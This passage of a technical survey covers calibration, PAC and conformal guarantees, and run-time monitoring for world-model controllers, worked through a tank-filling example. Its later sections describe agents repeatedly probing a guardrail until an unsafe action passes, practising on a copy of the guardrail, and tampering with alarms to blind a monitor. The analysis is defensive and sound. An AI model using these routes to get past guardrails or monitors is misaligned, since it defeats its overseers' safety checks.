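A verifier needs the predictions to hold for a whole day of 24 fills. The probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the miss probabilities for each fill (the union bound). To keep the total to at most 5%, the engineers can allow each fill an error rate of $0.05/24$, or about 0.2%.

Alternatively, the engineers can treat the whole day as one case and use the largest of its 24 errors as the score. The margin then covers all 24 fills together, so they don't need to divide the error rate. The table shows the least data each method needs, assuming the engineers calibrate each of the 24 fills separately for the union bound.

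| Error rate for the day | Union bound | One score per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 479 days | 19 days |
| 1% | 2,399 days | 99 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 239,999 days (657 years) | 9,999 days (27 years) |

If the network's errors don't depend on the time of day, the engineers can pool all the fills and collect the 479 cases the union bound requires in only 20 days.

If either method gives a margin of 0.31 metres and the brim is at 2 metres, the verifier can approve a day when the network predicts that no fill will end above 1.69 metres. The probability that the level stays below the brim all day is at least 95%, provided the day's errors are exchangeable with those in the calibration data.

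The union bound is nearly exact when the errors are independent. If each of 24 independent fills misses with a probability of $0.05/24$, the probability of at least one miss is 4.9%, close to the bound of 5%. The bound is much too cautious when errors occur together, because it counts a day with several misses once for each miss, up to 24 times.

Predictions made in the morning for the whole day also tend to get worse towards the evening, so a single margin large enough for the last fill would be needlessly wide for the first. The engineers can instead use separate data to choose a weight for each hour that makes the errors similar in size, then multiply the errors by these weights before taking the largest. A controller that measures the level before each fill only has to allow for the error of its next prediction.

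### Experiments with robots

Recent work applies these margins to latent world models. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) concludes that useful visual prediction and reliable constraint checking are separate requirements. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) calibrate both.

Their system measures the model's one-step errors on held-out transitions and divides the allowed error rate among the steps of a plan. The planner uses the resulting error margins to calculate a tube, a set of latent states that should contain the robot's actual path. It accepts a plan only if the whole tube is safe and lies in the region that the calibration data cover. A classifier decides which latent states are safe, and the team set its threshold using simulator images of known violations.

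The team compared this planner with versions that used the same model and safety constraint but had no error margins. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimetres. The planner with margins obeyed the limit in 94% of runs, and the versions without them in 25% to 31%. When two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle, the planner with margins was safe in 100% of runs, and the others in 69% to 78%. In a simpler task with a limit on a joint angle, all these versions were safe in every run.

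The learned filter from *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* was safe in none of the cube runs and in 37% of the rope runs. But it reached the goal in every rope run, while the planner with margins reached it in 89%.

These results show that margins can make a large difference, but they do not establish a very low accident rate. Nath and colleagues tested 35 combinations of start and goal per task, and 35 runs without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate of up to 8%, at 95% confidence. Their tests on real robot arms used only the planner without safety constraints. Their theorem assumes that errors during operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors, which they try to ensure by varying the starts and goals in the calibration runs.

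An earlier experiment in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues compared the union bound with using a single score for each path. A network predicted the paths of simulated pedestrians 20 steps ahead, with 596 paths for calibration and a target coverage of 95%. The union bound's ranges contained the whole path 99.4% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. With one score per path, the ranges contained the whole path 94.6% of the time, close to the target.

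Engineers can calibrate directly on the outcome, without a world model, if the controller will not change. Lindemann and colleagues did this for a neural network that balanced a pole on a simulated cart for 228 steps. The pole had to stay within 0.2 radians of upright and the cart within 4.5 units of its starting point. Using 100 runs, they guaranteed with 95% probability that a new run would stay inside both limits by at least 0.11. The guarantee applies only to that controller, so a different controller would need new runs. A calibrated world model can assess plans that nobody has tried, if its errors on those plans resemble the errors already measured.

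### Transition ranges from counts

A PAC guarantee states how large an error could be and how confident the engineers can be that the data were not misleading. The simplest version puts an upper limit on a transition probability by counting how often the transition occurred.

If an event occurred $k$ times in $n$ independent trials, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the probability $p$ that solves

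$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=\beta$$

After $k$ observed failures, the upper limit on the failure probability is the highest value at which a count of $k$ or fewer would still have probability at least $\beta$. The true probability is no higher than this limit, with confidence $1-\beta$. For example, if a tank overflowed twice in 1,000 fast fills, the 95% confidence limit is 0.0063, while Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit of 0.041.

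These limits can set the probability ranges in an interval Markov model. If 0.0063 applies before every fill, the worst case for a day of 24 fast fills is $1-0.9937^{24}\approx0.14$. Because the counts come from this tank, the limit holds whichever theory of the tank is true, and the engineers need neither a prior nor a posterior. But justifying a low limit takes many fills. To bound the day's risk by 0.001, they would need about 72,000 fast fills without an overflow, which would take about eight years at 24 fills a day.

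A model with many regions needs data from each. Suppose the engineers want to show that the probability of an unsafe transition is at most 0.003 in each of the 15,000 regions of an abstraction, as many as Adams and colleagues used in their largest example. To be 95% confident that all the limits hold at once, they would need about 4,200 clean transitions from every region, or 63 million in total.

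Even then, the count for a region is an average over the states the system visited. If most of the recorded fills in the "high" region began at 1.76 metres, the count provides little information about a fill that begins at 1.99 metres. The engineers would also need a limit on how fast the risk changes with the level.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach chooses a setting that would have been safe in every recorded case, then bounds how often it will fail in new ones. Suppose the engineers want the highest safe target level for the tank. On each of $N$ days, they record how far the worst fill finished above the network's prediction. If the largest excess over the $N$ days was 0.36 metres, they choose a target of 1.64 metres.

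Let $x_\varepsilon$ be the target at which the tank would overflow on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of days. The engineers can choose a higher target only if the tank would not have overflowed at $x_\varepsilon$ on any of the $N$ days. If the days are independent, the probability of no overflows is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With 299 days and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it is 0.0495, so the engineers can be 95% confident that the tank will overflow on at most 1% of days at the target they choose.

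With several settings to choose, the selected combination can fit the recorded days too closely. For $d$ settings in a convex problem, where the average of any two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, the general bound is

$$P(\text{failure rate}>\varepsilon)\le\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

With five settings, the number of days required rises from 299 to 913. Lindemann and colleagues note that researchers have recently extended the approach to nonconvex problems and shown how to recover conformal guarantees from it. The tank example suggests this connection, because adding the largest recorded excess is the same as using the highest conformal score.

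### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a distribution over models, so they look like a natural fit for a learned posterior. Let $P$ be a distribution chosen before seeing the data and $Q$ any other distribution over the same models. Each model has a loss between 0 and 1 on each record. With probability at least $1-\beta$ over $n$ independent records, a standard form of the bound holds for every $Q$ at once:

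$$L(Q)\le\hat L(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\beta)}{2n}}$$

For a model drawn from $Q$, $L(Q)$ is the expected loss on new data and $\hat L(Q)$ is the expected average loss on the records. The relative entropy $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. The bound holds even if $Q$ is not the exact posterior, $P is a poor prior, and every model is wrong. The 2024 bounds by Bengio and colleagues require the exact posterior and a true theory among the candidates.

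For the tank, let $P$ give each of the three theories a probability of one third, and let $Q$ be the usual weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The relative entropy is 0.74. Let the loss be the squared difference between a theory's predicted probability of an overflow and the outcome, counted as 1 for an overflow and 0 otherwise. If 1,000 fast fills include one overflow, the average loss on the records is 0.0019. With 95% confidence, the expected loss on new fills is then at most

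$$0.0019+\sqrt{\frac{0.74+7.14}{2000}}\approx0.065$$

This is too weak to be useful, because a model that always predicts no overflow has a loss of only 0.001 on these records. For a neural network, the relative entropy can be far larger. If it were 5,000, the engineers would need about 640,000 records to make the square root this small.

The bound also doesn't penalize a missing mode. If $Q$ leaves out the drifting-sensor theory and rescales the other two weights, the bound falls slightly, from 0.065 to 0.064. Removing the theory improves the average because it predicts many overflows that did not happen. A PAC-Bayes bound can therefore support a claim about average accuracy, but it can't show that a posterior has kept the theories that matter for safety.

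### When deployment differs from calibration

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Suppose the network's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.10 metres, and the sensor begins to drift by three millimetres a day after calibration. About a month later, every fill ends 0.10 metres higher than it otherwise would. The margin of 0.20 metres then fails on 16% of fills instead of 5%, while the calibration report still states 95% coverage. Three main conformal methods address this kind of change, and each either replaces exchangeability with another assumption or gives a weaker guarantee.

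Weighted conformal prediction allows the mix of inputs to change. If 10% of calibration fills were fast and half of future fills will be, each fast fill in the calibration data should count nine times as much as a slow one. The engineers must know these ratios, and the relation between the inputs and the outcome must stay the same, which rules out a drifting sensor.

Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. With 10 fast fills among the 99 and a fast fill to predict, the new fill alone carries 4.8% of the weight, so a finite margin at a 5% error rate is barely possible. If the calibration data contained no fast fills, there would be none to reweight.

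Robust conformal prediction keeps a coverage guarantee under any change in the data distribution up to a stated size. One measure of size is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most 0.02, calibrating for 97% coverage guarantees at least 95% coverage after the change. But someone has to justify the 0.02 limit, and for an error rate of one in 10,000, the limit would have to be below one in 10,000. Showing that the distance is that small would take about as much new data as calibrating again. Lindemann and colleagues warn that large shifts can make the margin infinite.

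Adaptive conformal prediction assumes nothing about how the data change. After each outcome, it updates the error rate used for the next margin:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the last range missed the actual level and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 0.05 and $\gamma=0.01$, one miss lowers the working rate from 0.05 to 0.0405, which widens the next range. The rate returns to 0.05 after 19 successful predictions, so it stays steady on average when one prediction in 20 misses.

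The guarantee covers only the long-run average. Misses can still cluster on days when the sensor is faulty, and the method needs the true level after each fill to detect them. This may be acceptable for small, harmless prediction errors, but if a miss means a toxic spill, the method corrects itself only after the spill has happened.

### When the controller changes the data

A controller that uses a conformal margin can invalidate that margin by changing how the system runs. The engineers may calibrate while the tank is usually half full, then run it nearly full because the margin is small enough to allow it. The network then has to predict fills that start at levels that were rare during calibration.

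In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues describe the same problem for robots, whose movements affect both what their cameras see and how pedestrians react. If the resulting change in the data is small enough, a robust margin can cover it. They expect the effect on pedestrians to be modest when a vehicle already keeps a generous distance.

Another solution is to calibrate at every point of a grid of states. The engineers could fill the tank to 201 known levels, one centimetre apart, and take at least 19 sensor readings at each. Suppose the largest of the 201 margins is 0.04 metres and neither the sensor nor the program that interprets it magnifies differences in level. Every level is within 0.005 metres of a tested one, which adds at most 0.01 metres to the error, so a margin of 0.05 metres is valid at every level, whichever controller is used. However, the sensor must not change after the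 tests, and the number of test points grows with the number of variables as quickly as the number of regions in an abstraction does.

The engineers could also freeze the new controller and its margin, then test them on fresh data collected with that controller running. If the test fails and they revise the controller, they need another test, and the error rates of repeated tests add up. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* suggests updating the error estimate continuously and planning less far ahead where the estimated error is large. None of these methods addresses the further problem that an agent searching for apparently safe actions will tend to select ones the model wrongly predicts are safe.

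### Harms absent from the data

Calibration data may contain no examples of the harm that matters most. A fault that affects one fill in 1,000 has a 91% chance of being absent from 99 calibration fills. A 95% guarantee can still hold, because such a rare fault can fit within the permitted 5% of misses, but the guarantee does not limit how severe those misses are. A level two centimetres outside the predicted range and a burst tank each count as one miss.

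Longer records lower the upper limit on risk only slowly. After a year of 8,760 fills without an overflow, the 95% upper limit on the risk per fill is 0.00034, which still allows an average of three overflows in the next year. The plant cannot collect enough data to show that an accident will not happen even once in a century. Simulated accidents can replace the missing data only if the simulator models them correctly, and real data were needed because it might not.

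A learned posterior can help here because it can give weight to a clogged drain even if drains have clogged only at other plants. However, that weight depends on the prior and the network, while conformal margins do not require either to be accurate. A plant could require both checks, approving a fill only if the widened prediction stays below the brim and no theory in the cautious set gives the fill an unacceptable risk. The margin would catch common errors missing from the posterior, and the cautious set would catch rare faults that the network has learned about from elsewhere. Both checks would still miss a clogged drain if the calibration data contained no clogs and the network had left them out.

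## Adding up the errors when an agent acts on the model

Proofs, posteriors and calibration data each limit a different error, so an operator who wants a single risk figure for a day's work has to add those errors up. Suppose the plant plans 24 slow fills, and a verifier has checked two theories, that the valve works normally and that it sticks. The tank could still overflow in four ways. It could overflow by chance even though a checked theory is true, or because an unchecked theory is true. The network could also have given the unchecked theories too little weight, or the real fills could differ from what the checked theories predict.

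### Deriving the sum

Let $C$ be the set of checked theories and $h_T$ the probability, under theory $T$, of at least one overflow during the day. Then

$$\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,h_T\;\le\;\max_{T\in C}h_T+P(T\notin C\mid D)$$

The first term is large enough to cover the checked theories because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. The second term covers the unchecked theories by assuming that harm is certain under each of them, as in the bound for a partial audit.

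The exact posterior is not available, so let $u$ be the weight that the network gives to the unchecked theories, and $\eta$ a limit on how far the exact weight could exceed $u$. Let $\varepsilon$ be a limit on the error of the checked theories in describing a single fill. Over $n$ fills, this adds at most $n\varepsilon$, so

$$P(\text{harm})\;\le\;\max_{T\in C}h_T+u+\eta+n\varepsilon$$

Of the two checked theories, the sticking valve gives the day the higher risk, 0.0024. The only unchecked theory in the table, the drifting sensor, has a weight of 0.010. If we assume a posterior error of 0.020 and a model error of 0.0001 per fill, the total is

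$$0.0024+0.010+0.020+0.0024\approx0.035$$

The posterior error makes up more than half of this total and is the hardest term to measure. A value of 0.020 would cover two missing theories with the same weight as the clogged drain, but no calibration test can show that there are only two. Better proofs would not help much, because the total would still be 0.030 if the first and last terms were zero. A safety case that left out the posterior error would report a total of 0.015.

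When the verifier checks the third theory, the drifting sensor, it finds a risk of 0.047 for the day. Including this theory in $C$ would raise the total, because the first term would rise by more than the second fell. Keeping it outside $C$ and multiplying its weight by its risk replaces 0.010 with 0.0005 and brings the total down to 0.025.

The sum limits only an average over the posterior, so it does not replace the cautious set. If the sensor is drifting, the risk is 0.047 whatever the sum is.

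### How model error grows over the day

In the term $n\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the probabilities of any outcome of one fill under the theory and in the real tank, from the same starting state. One can then pair each real fill with a simulated one so that the two have the same outcome with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. All $n$ pairs match with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and if they do, the real tank overflows only if the simulated one does. The real risk therefore exceeds the theory's by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is never more than $n\varepsilon$.

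In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) use this kind of argument to sharpen the standard result on how a model's errors affect predicted rewards. They point out that the usual proofs let the error accumulate past the point where the two models disagree about everything. The correction is negligible for 24 fills, but for a year of 8,760 fills the plain sum gives 0.88 and the sharper formula gives 0.58. No one can improve on the sharper formula without knowing more about the errors, because some cases match it exactly. For example, if the tank never overflows in theory but the real tank has a 0.0001 chance of overflowing on every fill, the two probabilities of an overflow during the year differ by exactly the amount the formula gives.

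The error grows faster if the operator predicts the number of overflows, because a mismatch on the first fill can affect all later fills. In the worst case, the error in the expected number is $0.0001\times(1+2+\dots+24)=0.03$. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same quadratic growth for predicted rewards.

Errors in a physical quantity can also grow with each step. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) bounds this growth for models without randomness. Suppose the model's prediction of the level is off by one centimetre per fill, and each fill multiplies any existing error by $L$. After 24 fills, the error is under 2 centimetres if $L=0.5$, up to 24 centimetres if $L=1$, and up to about 88 centimetres if $L=1.1$. The value of $L$ depends partly on the controller. A controller that reacts sharply to small differences in level will choose different fills in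 the model and in reality, which increases the error.

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues multiply reliabilities instead of adding errors. They write that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy proven safe relative to the model should be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For the tank, this is $0.9999^{24}=0.9976$, which leaves a risk of 0.0024. This risk matches the last term of the sum, but the calculation omits the other three terms.

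The footnote is meant only as a very simple example, and extending it to the other terms would be a mistake. There is a 0.030 chance that the true theory is one the verifier did not check or the network underweighted. Including that chance in $\varepsilon$ would lower the reliability to $0.97^{24}=0.48$. This repeats the mistake of drawing a new theory before every fill, since a wrong theory is counted 24 times in the product but only once in the sum. Over ten days, the sum rises only to 0.078, because the proof and model-error terms grow about tenfold while the other two stay the same.

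Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This keeps $n$ small, but renewal adds safety only if the new records could change the verifier's decision. For example, a day of slow fills without an overflow would hardly change any of the four terms.

### Why averages fail when an agent searches

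The limit $\varepsilon$ has to hold in every state the controller reaches, but tests usually measure an average. Suppose a theory is right in 999 of 1,000 states and wrong by 0.1 in the other, so its average error is 0.0001. If the controller keeps returning to the bad state, the error over 24 fills could reach $1-0.9^{24}=0.92$.

Some versions of the simulation lemma allow for this. The one in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the model's error over the states that the policy visits in the model. The one in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* adds a term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. Conformal error rates have the same weakness as other averages, because they describe ordinary cases rather than the ones an agent selects.

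Searching makes the problem much worse. Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes one unsafe action in 1,000. An agent that proposes a single unsafe action has a 0.1% chance of getting it through. An agent that tries 1,000 independent unsafe candidates finds at least one that passes with probability

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx0.63$$

The agent can cause harm without intending it if it prefers actions that happen to be unsafe, such as filling the tank close to the brim, and keeps trying until the guardrail accepts one.

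### Evidence from learned simulators

Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent plans or trains inside a learned model, have seen this for years. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) uses the term "model exploitation" for cases where the search finds places where the model predicts better outcomes than the agent would actually get.

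In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) measured the effect on four control tasks, with standard physics software standing in for the real world. They trained a simulator in the usual way, on a million steps collected by an agent that was trying to earn reward. They then trained a new policy entirely inside that simulator. In three of the four tasks, the policy performed poorly when they ran it in the physics software.

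Their alternative was to send the data-collecting agent wherever the simulator's errors were largest. Policies trained in the resulting simulators performed close to the best possible level in all four tasks. In a separate pendulum experiment, the method raised the simulator's average error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut its error in the most sensitive states from 0.178 to 0.081. Choosing by average error alone would have selected the simulator that was worse for control.

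Video models for robots have the same problem. According to *WoVR* (2026), errors accumulate in long simulated runs until the video shows the robot succeeding when it would really have failed, and training then pushes the policy towards these false successes. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that policies can learn to exploit a model's biases instead of learning actions that work.

An agent does not always exploit its model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual rewards on a task in which a two-link arm swings upright, and found only small differences over 30 test episodes. The paper attributes this to a short planning horizon and replanning at every step. It made this comparison on only one task, and acknowledges that its models of other environments may be less accurate.

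All these experiments measured task performance, and a planner that loses reward through model errors would not necessarily cause accidents. But a planner can exploit errors in predicted risk in the same way.

### Pessimism, limits on search and held-out models

A pessimistic planner assumes the worst where its model is uncertain. A common estimate of that uncertainty, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is how far the predictions of an ensemble's members lie from their average. Suppose four networks predict that a fill will end at about 1.70 metres and a fifth predicts 1.90. A pessimistic controller would plan for 1.90, and an optimistic one for about 1.70. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that always choosing the network with the most favourable prediction meant relying most on the least accurate networks.

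*StressDream* (2026) applies pessimism to a single video model by steering it towards bad outcomes. On every task, robot policies trained on these videos succeeded more often than policies trained on ordinary ones. But the search for bad outcomes can raise the score for "something bad happened" without meaningfully changing the video. The method also cannot produce an outcome that is missing from the model's distribution, so pessimism reduces the harm when the model gives a theory too little weight, but not when the model lacks that theory.

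Limiting an agent's search gives it fewer chances to find an error. In the example, an agent that may submit only ten candidates has at most a 1% chance of getting an unsafe action past the guardrail, compared with 63% for 1,000. The limit doesn't help if the agent can practise on its own copy of the guardrail. Shorter simulations also help. *WoVR* starts its simulated runs close to decisive moments, such as a gripper making contact, so that fewer errors build up beforehand. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, which would leave it no reason to keep optimizing.

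A held-out model is one the agent never uses in its search. Suppose 100 possible schedules all have a true risk of 0.02, and a schedule passes if the network estimates its risk to be below 0.01. If the estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.005, any one schedule has a 2.3% chance of passing, but the schedule with the lowest estimate passes 90% of the time. A held-out network with independent errors of the same size would pass that schedule only 2.3% of the time.

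Two networks trained on the same records will share some errors, so the real benefit is smaller. The second network also stops being held out if the agent can keep revising its plan until the plan passes both networks' checks. Dann and colleagues suggest testing simulators in a related way, by reporting the largest gap between predicted and actual performance over a set of policies not used in training.

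The most direct remedy is to collect more data. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits. One system in the survey therefore keeps retraining its simulator on the updated policy's runs. In a plant, however, this would mean running the fills that the model is most likely to get wrong, which may be too dangerous.

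### Run-time monitoring and fallback

Some errors show up in the plant's records before they cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup to take over when observations no longer fit the world model, because switching the controller off can itself be unsafe, as with a self-driving car in traffic. The backup would have a narrower safety specification and a world model that assumes less. For the tank, the backup might close the inlet and call an operator.

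Monitoring works well against slow changes if the plant has an independent measurement. Suppose a second level sensor, of a different type, normally differs from the first by random amounts with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The average difference over a day's 24 fills then has a standard deviation of only 2 centimetres. A monitor that triggers when this average exceeds 6 centimetres would give a false alarm about once in two years. If the first sensor began to drift by 3 millimetres a day, the monitor would trigger within two weeks about half the time and within three weeks almost always. The error would then be about 4 to 6 centimetres, which is harmless in a tank with 20 centimetres to spare.

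A monitor that only counts overflows is much less useful. Suppose it raises an alarm when the records are at least 20 times as probable under the drifting sensor's risk of 0.002 as under the sticking valve's 0.0001. If the valve is sticking, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. An overflow after one clean day raises the ratio to only 19, so an alarm requires a second overflow. With a drifting sensor, two overflows take about six weeks on average.

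Other failures also come too late for a monitor:

- **Sudden harm.** If a pipe bursts without warning, the first unusual observation is the accident.
- **Harm that outruns the backup.** The water can rise by a centimetre a second. If the backup needs ten seconds to close the inlet, the monitor has to trigger at least 10 centimetres below the brim.
- **A fault shared with the backup.** Closing the inlet is no remedy if the inlet valve is what has stuck.
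- **Tampering with the evidence.** An agent that disables the overflow alarm, the kind of tampering that Bengio and colleagues discuss, may also blind the monitor.

Ammann describes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup as one system. Separate proofs could miss a mismatch between them. For example, a backup proven safe when it takes over at 10 centimetres below the brim may not be safe if the monitor triggers only at five.

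If a monitor caught wrong theories in time in 90% of cases, and the backup always worked, the 0.030 for unchecked and underweighted theories would fall to 0.003 and the total to 0.008. Engineers can estimate the detection rate for known faults by deliberately introducing them. They can't do this for faults nobody has thought of, so a 90% detection rate for those is as hard to justify as the posterior error of 0.020.

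### Questions for a reviewer

| Term of the sum | Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst checked theory, 0.0024 | Does the proof cover this controller for all 24 fills, with one theory throughout each day? | A certificate that the reviewer can run through a small trusted checker |
| Unchecked theories, 0.010 | Which theories did the verifier leave out, and what would each one do to the tank? | A list of them with their weights, read by an engineer who knows the plant |
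| Posterior error, 0.020 | What could the network have missed, and where does the figure come from? | Tests with planted rare theories and with known theories kept out of training, plus an argued allowance for unknown ones |
| Model error per fill, 0.0001 | Does the limit hold in the states this controller seeks out? | A physical limit, or measurements from real fills that this controller chose |
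| Number of fills, 24 | What has to happen before the controller may continue tomorrow? | A written renewal rule, and records that could lead to a refusal |
| Posterior and model error under search | How many candidates can the agent try, and can it practise on a copy of the guardrail? | Submission logs, access controls, and the false-pass rate against an agent trained to find errors |
| Unchecked theories and posterior error, if the plant claims credit for a monitor | What would the monitor detect before an overflow, and how long does the backup need? | Drills with deliberately created faults, including faults in the sensor and the valve |
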